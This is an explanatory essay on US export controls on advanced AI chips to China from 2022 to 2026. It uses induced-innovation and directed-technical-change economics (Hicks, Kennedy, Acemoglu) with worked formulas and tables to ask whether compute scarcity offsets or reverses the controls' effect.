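# Induced innovation and restrictions on the inputs to AI development

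## What is restricted, and the claim that restriction backfires

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export to China of the advanced chips that companies use to develop artificial intelligence (AI). A common objection is that this policy defeats itself, because engineers in a country denied chips will find methods that need fewer of them or will make their own. On this view, the country may end up better placed than if it had kept buying chips from abroad.

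The objection applies an idea from the British economist John Hicks, who proposed in 1932 that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists use the term induced innovation for innovation that happens, or takes the form it does, because an input became scarcer or more expensive. Restrictions plausibly induce some innovation, but it is harder to determine how much. The amount matters because a country that loses half its chips and learns to get ten percent more out of the rest is still much worse off.

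### The inputs to AI development

Developing an AI model takes compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is processing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Developers use it to test new ideas, to train models (a long computation in which a model learns from data) and to run the finished models for users. Algorithms are the methods used, including the model's design, the training procedure and the software that spreads the work over thousands of chips. Data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from. Skilled people are the researchers and engineers who devise the methods and build and run the systems.

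An input restriction is a rule that limits how much of some input to AI development an actor can obtain. Governments have concentrated on compute because chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, whereas algorithms spread through publications and people who change jobs, and data is easy to copy. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, adds that China is well supplied with data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, so compute is one of the few inputs that are both scarce and open to outside control. The paper cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index figures showing that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025. The supply of chipmaking equipment is similarly concentrated, with the United States, Europe and Japan accounting for 89 percent of the value added in that industry.

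Chips alone do not determine what a developer can achieve, because methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer obtains per unit of compute. If a new training method reaches with 50 chips a result that used to take 100 chips for the same length of time, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

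A laboratory with 100 units of physical compute and an efficiency of 1 has an effective compute of 100. If its methods become twice as efficient over the next year and its chips stay the same, its effective compute rises to 200. A laboratory with only 40 units of physical compute would need an efficiency of 5 to match that. The formula is an approximation, since some methods help only at large scale and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. But it is accurate enough to illustrate the objection's premise that a developer who cannot add chips can still try to raise efficiency.

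### The US controls, 2022 to 2026

A Chinese developer can get compute by buying advanced foreign chips, using chips made in China, or renting time on chips in a third country. Rules from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now affect all three routes, though they began to at different times.

The first controls came on 7 October 2022, when BIS issued a rule on advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. The agency restated the rule's scope a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the 2022 rule by selling versions in China with slower links between chips, which kept them under the limits. New rules in October 2023 closed this loophole. They also broadened the China-wide licence requirement of 2022, according to *More Products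 and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, which halted sales, but in July it said it would grant the licences. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. BIS turned that decision into a rule on 15 January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, but it now reviews them case by case if the chip stays below two technical ceilings. The first limits memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. The second limits total processing performance (TPP),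 which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The exporter must also show that US customers will not have to wait for their own orders, must submit each shipment to an independent US laboratory for testing, and may send China no more than half the quantity it ships to US customers.

Far fewer chips reached China than these terms allowed. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the two firms had asked to sell, according to congressional committee figures reported in PBS News's *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But in July the official in charge of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun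 shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing caused part of the delay by requiring its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, dated the first deliveries to August and added that most of what each buyer could purchase had to stay outside mainland China. The scarcity that Chinese laboratories face is therefore partly their own government's doing, and US policy is not responsible for all of its effects.

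As of December 2026, the licence requirement for advanced chips remains in force. BIS still presumes denial for chips above the H200 class and decides case by case on the H200 and weaker chips. In practice, licensed sales have shrunk again. In November, PBS News reported, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite its approvals, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sales of these older chips needed no further restriction.

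Controls on chipmaking equipment limit China's ability to make replacements for the chips it can no longer buy. The October 2022 rule already covered some equipment, and one of the two October 2023 rules covered only equipment, as BIS explained in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more machines, along with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The Netherlands and Japan, home to some of the largest equipment makers, have their own restrictions. These controls remain in place, and a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would tighten them. Chip controls give China a stronger motive to build its own industry, in which Huawei is the main designer of AI chips. Equipment controls matter to the argument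 about backfiring because they make it harder for China to act on that motive.

Remote access to chips was the last route to come under control. A company with its headquarters in China already needed a US licence to acquire advanced chips, even for a data centre abroad. But it could rent computing time in someone else's data centre, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Chinese companies trained models this way in Thailand and Malaysia. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and nothing replaced it for the next year and a half.

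The replacement is an interim final rule with the number RIN 0694-AK50, which BIS titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). ("Interim final" means that the rule binds at once, while the agency still takes comments.) It took effect on 19 November 2026 and has several parts:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.
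- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions.
- Chip designers in China and certain other countries have fewer ways to get advanced chips made in foreign factories without a licence.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as a total of 12,000,000 TPP, in one data centre or across several linked ones. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 such chips. Leading companies train their models on much larger clusters, but a Chinese customer could still rent a modest research cluster without crossing the threshold. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above it have 90 days,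 until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. As of December 2026, the control on remote access is law, but much of its effect on existing rentals is still to come.

The policy has changed direction several times in two years, which affects the incentive to innovate around it. A laboratory that expects to regain access to the chips next year has less reason to redesign its methods or move to unfamiliar domestic hardware than one that expects never to regain access.

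### Partial offset, full offset and reversal

Measuring how much of a restriction's effect such innovation undoes requires a baseline. Suppose that without a restriction, the laboratory in the earlier example would have had 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 2, giving it 200 units of effective compute. An export control cuts its chips to 40 units. If its methods develop as they would have without the control, it has 80 units of effective compute, a loss of 120. The amount it recovers depends on how far scarcity pushes its efficiency above 2.

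| Efficiency reached | Effective compute with 40 units | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | No offset |
| 3 | 120 | Partial offset: the laboratory regains 40 of the 120 units lost |
| 5 | 200 | Full offset |
| 6 | 240 | Reversal |

A partial offset undoes some of the restriction's effect, a full offset undoes all of it, and a reversal leaves the target better off than with no restriction. Only a reversal is a backfire in the strict sense, although after a full offset the restricting country has given up its export revenue for nothing. For a full offset, a laboratory left with a fraction *f* of its compute needs 1/*f* times the efficiency it would otherwise have had, in this case 2.5 times. New sources of chips can also offset the restriction. If a domestic supplier provided 20 more units, the laboratory would reach 120 at an efficiency of 2, without any further improvement in its methods.

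The right baseline for judging the control is where the laboratory would have been without it, which is easy to confuse with where it started. With a partial offset, the laboratory ends the year at 120, 40 percent below the 200 it would otherwise have reached. Someone who compared 120 with the starting level of 100 would see progress on less than half the chips and might conclude that the control had failed. The same person might credit scarcity with tripling the laboratory's efficiency, from 1 to 3, when it would have doubled anyway. Nobody can observe the unrestricted case directly, and much of the disagreement about what Chinese laboratories have achieved under the controls comes from different guesses about it.

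### Capability, gap and dependence

Whether a restriction works also depends on its goal, and at least three measures are in use. The first is the target's absolute capability. The November 2026 rule's references to weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage fit this measure, since a model that can help with either is dangerous whether or not someone else has a better one. The second is the gap between the target and the leader, which matters for the January 2026 rule's aim of maintaining US technological superiority. The third is the target's dependence on foreign supply. A country that relies on US chips is a customer and is also exposed to later controls.

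A single restriction can fail by one of these yardsticks and succeed by another. Suppose that while the laboratory with the partial offset goes from 100 to 120, an unrestricted US competitor goes from 200 to 400. The control has failed if it was meant to hold the restricted laboratory at its old level. But it has succeeded if it was meant to widen the gap, because the US lead has grown from 2 times to 3.3 times and would have stayed at 2 without the control. The third yardstick can give a different result again. After the November tightening, experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected China to have less access to chips in the short term and Beijing therefore to have a stronger incentive to develop its own.

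Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, is the best-known advocate of the view that controls backfire. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, describes him and his allies as arguing that tighter controls speed China toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on US compute. The note places the AI developer Anthropic and many advocates of strict technology controls on the other side. They argue that the US has only months to use its lead in compute as AI approaches the point of building its own successors, and that any delay in tightening controls risks losing that lead to China. The American Action Forum, whose position falls between the two, cites the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as a sign that adaptation can counteract a shortage of compute, and concludes that controls can slow China's progress but should not be expected to stop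 it.

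## How scarcity changes the direction of research: from Hicks to Acemoglu

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), Hicks explained why so many inventions save labour. He wrote that a change in the relative prices of factors of production (inputs such as labour and capital) prompts invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". He was thinking of Europe, where capital had grown faster than the workforce for several centuries. This had made labour relatively expensive and given inventors a reason to save it.

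Some critics of the chip controls make a stronger claim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings Institution article arguing that the controls may have accelerated Chinese progress. That claim is about the total pace of progress, which could slow even while efficiency research flourishes, whereas Hicks's sentence is only about the direction of research, or which kinds of invention people work on. Economists took about seventy years to work out when Hicks's claim holds.

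### Salter's objection

The economist W. E. G. Salter raised the main difficulty with Hicks's theory in 1960. "The entrepreneur is interested in reducing costs in total, not particular costs", he wrote. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) quotes the passage at length. A firm whose wage bill has risen welcomes any invention that cuts its costs by a thousand dollars, whether the invention saves labour or machinery. The firm will probably also use fewer workers and more machines, but it can do that with existing methods. Economists call this substitution, and Hicks's critics thought he had confused it with invention.

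William Fellner made the argument more exact. A competitive firm hires each input until the last unit brings in just what it costs, so at that point no input is a better bargain than another, however high its price. Fellner (1962), in *Does the Market Direct the Relative Factor-Saving Effects of Technological Progress?*, gave the example of a firm that finds it most profitable to combine five units of cheap capital with each unit of expensive labour. The firm gains most from an invention that makes this combination more productive, but it has no reason to prefer an invention that leans toward saving labour over an equally large one that leans toward saving capital.

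Fellner attached two conditions to this result: neither kind of invention is easier to make than the other, and nobody rations inputs to individual firms. An export control is close to such rationing.

Rosenberg's own reply to Salter drew on the history of engineering. He agreed that the market rewards every cost reduction alike, and concluded that this incentive is too general to explain why engineers search in one direction. In his account, they work on the tightest constraint in their existing process. In 1900 the engineer Frederick W. Taylor and his associates demonstrated a new steel that cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Machine-tool makers redesigned the frames, drives and controls because existing tools could not withstand the strain, and the price of these parts had little to do with the decision.

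A laboratory short of chips has this kind of obvious bottleneck, so Rosenberg's work gives some support to the idea that chip controls steer research. He also warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. In his cases the search succeeded, so they cannot show how often such searches succeed.

### Kennedy's frontier

Charles Kennedy offered a formal answer in 1964. A laboratory that spends 80 million dollars a year on compute and 20 million on staff illustrates the logic. As Salter argued, the laboratory values every dollar saved equally, but its researchers choose between inventions that can save different amounts. They might choose between a method that cuts the compute needed for a task by 10 percent and one that cuts the staff time by 10 percent. The first saves 8 million dollars and the second 2 million, so if both are equally hard to find, the laboratory should look for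 the first.

Kennedy described the available choices with a curve that later economists call the innovation possibilities frontier. It shows how much progress on one input a firm must give up to get more progress on another. Let g_C be the yearly growth in the productivity of compute, g_L the growth in the productivity of research labour, and s the share of compute in total cost. The firm chooses the point on the frontier with the highest value of

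s × g_C + (1 − s) × g_L

The firm's costs fall at a rate equal to its rate of progress on compute (g_C) plus its rate of progress on labour (g_L), each weighted by that input's share of costs. Suppose the firm can choose any pair of rates, in percent a year, for which g_C² + g_L² = 100. If compute accounts for half of costs, costs fall fastest with 7.1 percent progress on each input. If compute accounts for 80 percent, they fall fastest with 9.7 percent on compute and 2.4 percent on labour.

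In this model, research follows an input's share of cost, which need not rise with its price. When chips become more expensive, a firm buys fewer of them, so its total spending on chips may rise or fall. The direction depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Hicks introduced in the same 1932 book. It measures how easily one input replaces another. If the relative price of an input rises by 1 percent, firms reduce their relative use of it by σ percent. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. Firms cannot easily do without the expensive input, so its share of cost rises and they direct more research toward it. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and firms cut their use of the expensive one so much that its share falls and they direct less research toward it. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, points out that this makes the theory subtler than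 Hicks's sentence, since scarcity attracts research only when σ is below 1.

The elasticity also determines whether the direction of research stabilizes. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor prices and technical change*, recounts a 1965 result by Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps. When σ is below 1, progress on an expensive input reduces its share of cost, which weakens the incentive for further progress on it. When σ is above 1, progress raises that share and strengthens the incentive, so research keeps moving further in one direction.

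This literature faded in the 1970s, partly because William Nordhaus argued in 1973 that the theory had no foundations. The model took Kennedy's frontier as given and did not explain who did the research, what it cost them or how they earned a return on it. It also did not explain why a firm would maximise the current rate at which its costs fall and ignore its profits over time, a problem Paul Samuelson had already noticed in 1965.

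Economists at the time lacked the mathematics for the obvious fix, which was to model firms as maximising profit. A firm that doubles its compute and staff doubles its output, and if it can also double the productivity of both, its output quadruples. A firm that can sell any amount at the going price would then always gain by expanding further, so the model has no solution.

### Acemoglu's model

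Around 1990, Paul Romer and others solved this problem by modelling inventors separately from the firms that use their technology. The firms compete with one another, while each inventor has a monopoly on one technology and earns the profit from selling it. Daron Acemoglu in 1998 and Michael Kiley in 1999 let these inventors choose which input to work on. Economists call the resulting theory directed technical change.

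Acemoglu first applied his theory to wages. The number of college-educated workers in the United States grew quickly in the 1970s, which should have lowered the premium they earned over other workers. The premium did fall at first, but it rose sharply in the 1980s. Acemoglu argued that a larger educated workforce is a larger market for technologies that educated workers use, so inventors made more of them, which raised demand for those workers. Hicks and his followers had considered only how high prices direct invention, not the effect of market size.

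*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) sets out the general version. The model has two inputs, which can be skilled and unskilled labour or capital and labour. Here they are compute (C) and research labour (L). This choice of inputs is only an illustration, since Acemoglu did not design the model for AI.

Suppose developing AI takes two kinds of work. Compute-heavy work, such as training runs, uses chips and technology made for them, such as software that wastes fewer operations. Labour-heavy work uses researchers and technology made for them, such as tools for writing and checking code. N_C is the stock of compute-augmenting technology, which lets each unit of compute do more work, so effective compute is N_C × C, where C is the amount of compute. N_L is the stock of technology that does the same for researchers.

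Inventors work on whichever kind of technology promises more profit. The value of a new compute technology (V_C), relative to that of a new labour technology (V_L), is

V_C / V_L = (p_C / p_L)^(1/β) × (C / L)

where p_C and p_L are the prices of the two kinds of work and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the price effect. When compute is scarce, compute-heavy work is expensive, so technology that produces more of it is valuable. The second term is the market size effect. When compute is scarce, there are fewer chips on which anyone can use the technology, so an inventor sells less of it. A restriction on chips sets off both effects at once, and they pull in opposite directions.

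Their relative strength depends on σ. Suppose a control cuts compute to a quarter of its previous level while the number of researchers stays the same. A method that makes all compute 10 percent more productive is worth roughly 10 percent of the value of the compute in use, which is price times quantity. Because the quantity has fallen to a quarter, the method becomes more valuable only if the relative price of compute more than quadruples. With σ = 0.5, the price rises 16-fold, and the method's value relative to an equal advance for researchers quadruples. With σ = 2, the price only doubles, and the method's relative value halves.

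Research then moves toward the more profitable technology. As that technology piles up, each further addition to it becomes less valuable, and the movement stops when both kinds are equally profitable again. Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture notes, derives the long-run results. With w_C and w_L for the prices of the two inputs, and ∝ for "is proportional to", they are

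N_C / N_L ∝ (C / L)^(σ−1)

w_C / w_L ∝ (C / L)^(σ−2)

The second formula comes from putting the first into the ordinary demand relation, which holds for any given state of technology:

w_C / w_L ∝ (N_C / N_L)^((σ−1)/σ) × (C / L)^(−1/σ)

If technology did not respond, only the last term would change. The difference between that case and the long-run result is the effect of induced innovation on the relative price of compute.

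### A cut in compute to one quarter

The table applies these formulas to the same cut. Each figure is a multiple of the value before the restriction.

| σ | Compute-augmenting technology relative to labour-augmenting | Relative price of compute, technology fixed | Relative price of compute, after technology adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 0.25 |

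With σ = 0.5, Hicks's prediction comes true. Compute-augmenting technology doubles relative to the other kind, so the relative price of compute rises 8-fold rather than 16-fold. With σ = 2, compute-augmenting technology instead falls to a quarter of its former relative level, because inventors prefer to develop technology for researchers, who are now the larger market. The same restriction can therefore increase or reduce research into compute efficiency, depending on how easily researchers can substitute for chips. Estimates of σ for AI research conflict.

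Even if the whole doubling at σ = 0.5 comes from better compute-augmenting technology, the offset falls well short of complete. A laboratory left with a quarter of its chips would have half the effective compute it would have had without the control, so it would recover a third of its loss. Full recovery would need a fourfold rise, which the formula gives only when σ is zero, meaning that researchers cannot replace compute at all. In practice, part of the doubling would come from neglect of the other technology, since a researcher who moves to compute efficiency stops working on something else. A change of direction therefore cannot explain a backfire without an increase in the total pace of research.

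The lecture notes also describe the transition from the old state to the new one. In the basic model, all research goes into one kind of technology until N_C / N_L reaches its new long-run value, and then both kinds grow at the same rate. With σ = 0.5, inventors would work only on compute efficiency for a while. Real laboratories do not switch so completely, but extrapolating from a burst of efficiency gains in the first years after a restriction could still mislead, because the burst may be a one-time adjustment, after which efficiency grows no faster than other technology.

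### Augmenting an input and favouring it

Inventors respond to a shortage of chips in opposite ways at σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, yet in both cases the relative price of compute ends up lower than it would have been with technology fixed. This can happen because a technology can augment an input, by making each unit do more work, without being biased toward it. Economists call a technology biased toward an input if, at given quantities of both inputs, it raises the value of an extra unit of that input relative to an extra unit of the other.

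An extreme case shows how a technology can augment one input but be biased toward another. Suppose that every research project needs exactly one researcher and 100 training runs. A laboratory has ten researchers but only enough chips for 500 runs, so it completes five projects and could complete more with more chips. Then its engineers find a method that raises the capacity of the same chips to 1,200 runs. The laboratory now completes ten projects, with runs to spare. The method augmented compute but was biased toward labour, because one more researcher would now add a project, while one more chip would add nothing.

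The same reversal occurs, less starkly, whenever σ is below 1. A restriction on compute then induces more compute-augmenting technology, which lowers the relative value of an additional chip. When σ is above 1, technology that augments an input also favours it. The restriction then induces less compute-augmenting technology, which again lowers the relative value of an additional chip. Technology does not change relative values only when σ = 1. Acemoglu uses the term weak equilibrium bias for this tendency of technology to shift in favour of the input that has become relatively more abundant, which after a chip restriction is research labour.

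Acemoglu (2007), in *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, showed that the result extends, under weak conditions, beyond technologies that simply multiply one input to those that change how easily one input can replace another. Some of the most useful responses to a chip shortage in AI might be of the second kind, such as a method that lets researchers replace large-scale trial and error with careful design.

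So whether Hicks was right depends on what "economizing" means, an ambiguity that Acemoglu discusses in his 2014 essay. If it means that technology makes firms want less of the scarce input than they otherwise would at the same prices, then the theorem supports him. If it means that inventors concentrate on getting more out of each unit of the scarce input, he was right only for σ below 1. People who predict that chip controls will lead to highly efficient algorithms are relying on the second meaning, so they are assuming a low σ.

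The last row of the table shows more than weak bias. With σ = 3, the relative price of compute falls to a quarter of its original level even though there is less compute. Acemoglu calls this strong equilibrium bias, and in the basic model it requires σ above 2. The laboratory would no longer pay much for an extra chip compared with an extra researcher. But a smaller supply of either input lowers long-run growth in this model, so strong bias is not the reversal that critics of the controls have in mind, in which the laboratory achieves more than it would have with all its chips.

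Strong bias is also uncertain in the case for which Acemoglu developed the theory. In the basic model, it requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 2. His lecture notes put most estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled workers at 1.4 to 2, so the basic model can't explain the full rise in the college premium without some outside cause. The threshold drops below 2 if past research in one line makes further research in that line easier, which Acemoglu calls state dependence, but the strength of that effect is hard to measure.

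### Quotas and the shadow price

The theory describes inputs that become more expensive, whereas export controls limit which chips a supplier may sell and to whom. A Chinese laboratory may be unable to buy a restricted chip even if its list price has not changed.

In this situation, research is guided by the shadow price, which is what one more unit of a rationed input would be worth to its user. Suppose a laboratory may use at most a million chip-hours a year at 2 dollars each and would pay up to 6 dollars for one more, so that its shadow price is 6 dollars. A new method that does the same work with 10 percent fewer hours frees 100,000 hours a year. Without the quota, those hours would be worth 200,000 dollars to the laboratory, the amount it saves by not buying them. Under the quota they are worth up to 600,000 dollars, because the laboratory can use them for work it had no capacity to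 do.

Salter's firm does not care where it saves a dollar, since it can spend that dollar on whatever it needs most. But a laboratory under a compute quota cannot use a dollar saved on salaries to buy another chip-hour, so it has a specific reason to look for methods that save compute. This is why Fellner excluded rationing from his result.

That incentive depends on how long the laboratory expects the quota to last. If the method costs 1.2 million dollars to develop and stays useful for three years, then, ignoring interest, it is worth 600,000 dollars in total without a quota. It is worth up to 1.8 million with a quota that lasts all three years. If the laboratory expects the quota to end after one year, the method is worth at most 1 million, so developing it would lose money.

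However, an unreliable supply can also be a reason to innovate. Rosenberg argued that strikes drove nineteenth-century British manufacturers to mechanise at least as much as high wages did, because owners could not tolerate the uncertainty. After a long engineers' strike in 1851, the manufacturer James Nasmyth introduced self-acting machines and halved his workforce of 1,500. Repeated changes in chip policy might similarly push Chinese laboratories to innovate, by making it riskier to depend on foreign chips.

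Gaps in the controls put a ceiling on the shadow price. If the laboratory in the example can rent as many hours as it likes in a third country for 3 dollars each, it will never pay 6 dollars for one more. The three years of savings are then worth 900,000 dollars, and the project fails again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries and on stopping buyers from obtaining equivalent compute through cloud services or by combining weaker chips, but do not themselves provide the means to do either. Each such gap reduces the harm a control does to its target and, for the same reason, the innovation it induces. Closing a gap, as the November 2026 rule on remote access aims to do, should increase both.

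Shadow prices also differ between laboratories and between features of a chip. A company with a large stockpile may hardly notice a new control, while a newcomer that needs chips this year faces a very high shadow price. If the two can rent compute to each other, the rent will move toward a common level. When a rule restricts one property of a chip, such as its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, the shadow price attaches to that property. The theory then predicts research into methods that need less of that property, rather than improvements in every kind of algorithmic efficiency.

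### How well the assumptions fit AI

Acemoglu's model separates inventors from users, but the leading AI laboratories develop many of their methods in-house and use them on their own chips. The price effect works in much the same way in such a company, but the market size effect changes. An inventor who sells to everyone considers all the compute in the market, while a laboratory that keeps its methods secret considers only its own. If ten laboratories each hold a tenth of a country's chips and share nothing, a 10 percent gain in efficiency is worth a tenth as much to each of them as to a single seller who could collect the full value from all ten. Each may also fund research into the same discovery separately. Publishing the methods spreads the benefit without compensating the inventor. The research response in a divided industry could therefore be weaker than in the model. Makers of chips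 and software tools fit the original assumption better because they sell to many laboratories.

The model also treats the economy as closed, whereas a US export control restricts compute mainly in one country and much AI technology circulates worldwide. Acemoglu describes an extension, developed with Fabrizio Zilibotti in 2001, in which rich countries in the North do all the research and poorer countries in the South copy the results for free. Northern inventors earn nothing in the South, so they design technology for the North's mix of inputs, which has more skilled labour than the South's. The South can use this technology, but it does not suit the South well. If the South paid for the technology, inventors would give more weight to the South's needs.

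The extension suggests that a foreign chip supplier shut out of China has little commercial reason to develop technology for laboratories short of compute. Chinese laboratories can still adopt published foreign methods, but companies with far more compute will have designed many of them for their own use. The mismatch may be smaller than in Acemoglu and Zilibotti's example, since American laboratories also pay heavily for compute and gain from using less of it.

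The size of the induced response therefore depends on whose scarcity inventors respond to. Suppose that China would have had 20 percent of the world's compute and a control removes three quarters of that. World compute falls by 15 percent, and with σ = 0.5, inventors who serve the whole world would raise compute-augmenting technology by only about 8 percent relative to the other kind. If suppliers sell the withheld chips to customers elsewhere, world compute does not fall and these inventors do not respond. But inventors who work only for Chinese laboratories face the full cut to one quarter, and by the same formula they would double compute-augmenting technology relative to the other kind. Most of the response that Hicks's argument predicts must then come from research done in China or aimed at Chinese users, by people who have less compute to do it with.

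## Whether scarcity speeds up or slows down progress as a whole

The controls would backfire only if they sped up progress as a whole, and research can change direction without speeding up. Suppose a laboratory makes ten advances a year, three of them in compute efficiency. After losing most of its chips, it makes six a year, four of them in compute efficiency. Its research has shifted toward saving compute, as Hicks predicted, but its total progress has slowed by 40 percent.

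### Habakkuk's thesis

The best-known argument that scarcity speeds up progress comes from the British economic historian H. J. Habakkuk, who argued in 1962 that technology advanced faster in the nineteenth-century United States than in Britain because American labour was scarce. Cheap, fertile land let Americans earn a good living by farming, so manufacturers had to pay high wages to attract workers. In Habakkuk's view, this gave American manufacturers more reason than British ones to replace workers with machines.

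*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) reviews similar arguments by other historians. Robert Allen attributes the Industrial Revolution largely to high British wages. The spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine saved labour in cotton manufacturing, and spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where wages were lower. Mark Elvin uses cheap labour to explain why Chinese producers abandoned a sophisticated fourteenth-century wheel for spinning hemp and did not use it for cotton.

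These cases are better evidence about the direction of technological progress than about its pace. They show that labour-saving machines spread where labour was expensive, which is compatible with slower progress on everything else. Critics of Habakkuk point out that interest rates were high in America, so machines were expensive there too. Scarce labour can also hold technology back, because it leaves fewer workers to use a new machine and lowers the profits of the firms that might buy it. In most standard models of economic growth, labour scarcity slows technological progress.

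### Acemoglu's theorem

Acemoglu worked out when each side is right. In his main model, an inventor with a monopoly decides how advanced to make a technology, weighing the cost of developing it against the profit from selling it to competing firms. He calls technology strongly labour-saving if an advance lowers labour's marginal product (the extra output from one more worker), and strongly labour-complementary if an advance raises it. Labour scarcity encourages advances in the first case and discourages them in the second.

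If an advance makes an extra worker less valuable, then an extra worker also makes the advance less valuable, and losing a worker makes it more valuable. For example, a robot that packs boxes by itself is worth most to a warehouse that cannot find packers. A better hand-held scanner, which helps each packer work faster, is worth less to that warehouse than to one with a full staff.

Acemoglu found that technology tends to be strongly labour-saving where machines take over tasks from workers, but in many of the models economists use most, it never is. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, for example, where each input earns a constant share of income, advances always raise labour's marginal product, so labour scarcity always slows them. He also notes that wages have risen with technology over the long run, which suggests that most technology has been labour-complementary. But he shows that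 rising wages are compatible with strongly labour-saving technology, since machines that replace workers today may add to the knowledge that raises wages later.

### When a shortage of compute makes a laboratory more efficient

The theorem holds for any input, so it can be applied to compute instead of labour. The model below applies the theorem in this way and is not a published result.

Suppose a laboratory gets a value V(E) from its effective compute E, which equals A × C, where A is its algorithmic efficiency and C its physical compute. More effective compute is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the last. Reaching efficiency A costs K(A) in research. A quota fixes C, and the laboratory chooses A to make the following as large as possible:

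V(AC) − K(A)

It keeps improving its methods until the benefit of a little more efficiency equals the cost:

C × V'(AC) = K'(A)

Here V' is the value of one more unit of effective compute, and K' is the cost of one more unit of efficiency. A cut in compute causes both the market size effect and the price effect within a single laboratory. C falls, which lowers the left side, but V' rises.

Differentiating the left side with respect to C shows which effect is larger:

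V'(E) + E × V''(E) = V'(E) × (1 − ρ), where ρ = −E × V''(E) / V'(E)

V'' is the rate at which V' changes as E grows. ρ (rho) is therefore the percentage by which the value of another unit of effective compute falls when the laboratory has 1 percent more of it. If ρ is above 1, the expression is negative, so a loss of compute raises the benefit of research and the laboratory chooses a higher A. If ρ is below 1, the laboratory responds to the loss by choosing a lower A.

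The same expression gives the effect of higher efficiency on the marginal value of compute. In terms adapted from Acemoglu, an advance is strongly compute-saving when ρ is above 1 and strongly compute-complementary when ρ is below 1.

In practice, how a chip shortage changes the value of an improvement to a laboratory depends on whether each doubling of effective compute is worth more or less than the previous one. Losing half its chips sets a laboratory back by one doubling. If each doubling is worth less than the one before, an improvement is worth more to the laboratory after the loss than before it.

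The table shows results under three possible value functions for a laboratory that loses three quarters of its compute, assuming that research cost rises with the square of A. The last two columns are multiples of what the laboratory would have had without the restriction.

| V(E) | ρ | Value of each further doubling | Efficiency chosen | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √E | 0.5 | Rises | 0.63 | 0.16 |
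| log E | 1 | Stays the same | 1 | 0.25 |
| −1/√E | 1.5 | Falls | 1.32 | 0.33 |

With V = √E, scarcity discourages research into efficiency, and the laboratory ends up with 16 percent of its former effective compute, compared with 25 percent if its methods had stayed the same. With V = log E, the two effects cancel. With V = −1/√E, which rises toward an upper limit of zero, scarcity encourages research and the laboratory becomes 32 percent more efficient, but it recovers only about a tenth of the effective compute it lost.

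The laboratory cannot fully offset the loss of chips here, whatever the value of ρ, as long as each further gain in efficiency costs at least as much as the last. If it did restore its old effective compute, another unit of effective compute would be worth the same as before. But each further efficiency gain would apply to fewer chips, so research would bring less benefit than before at no lower cost, and the laboratory would have stopped before reaching that point.

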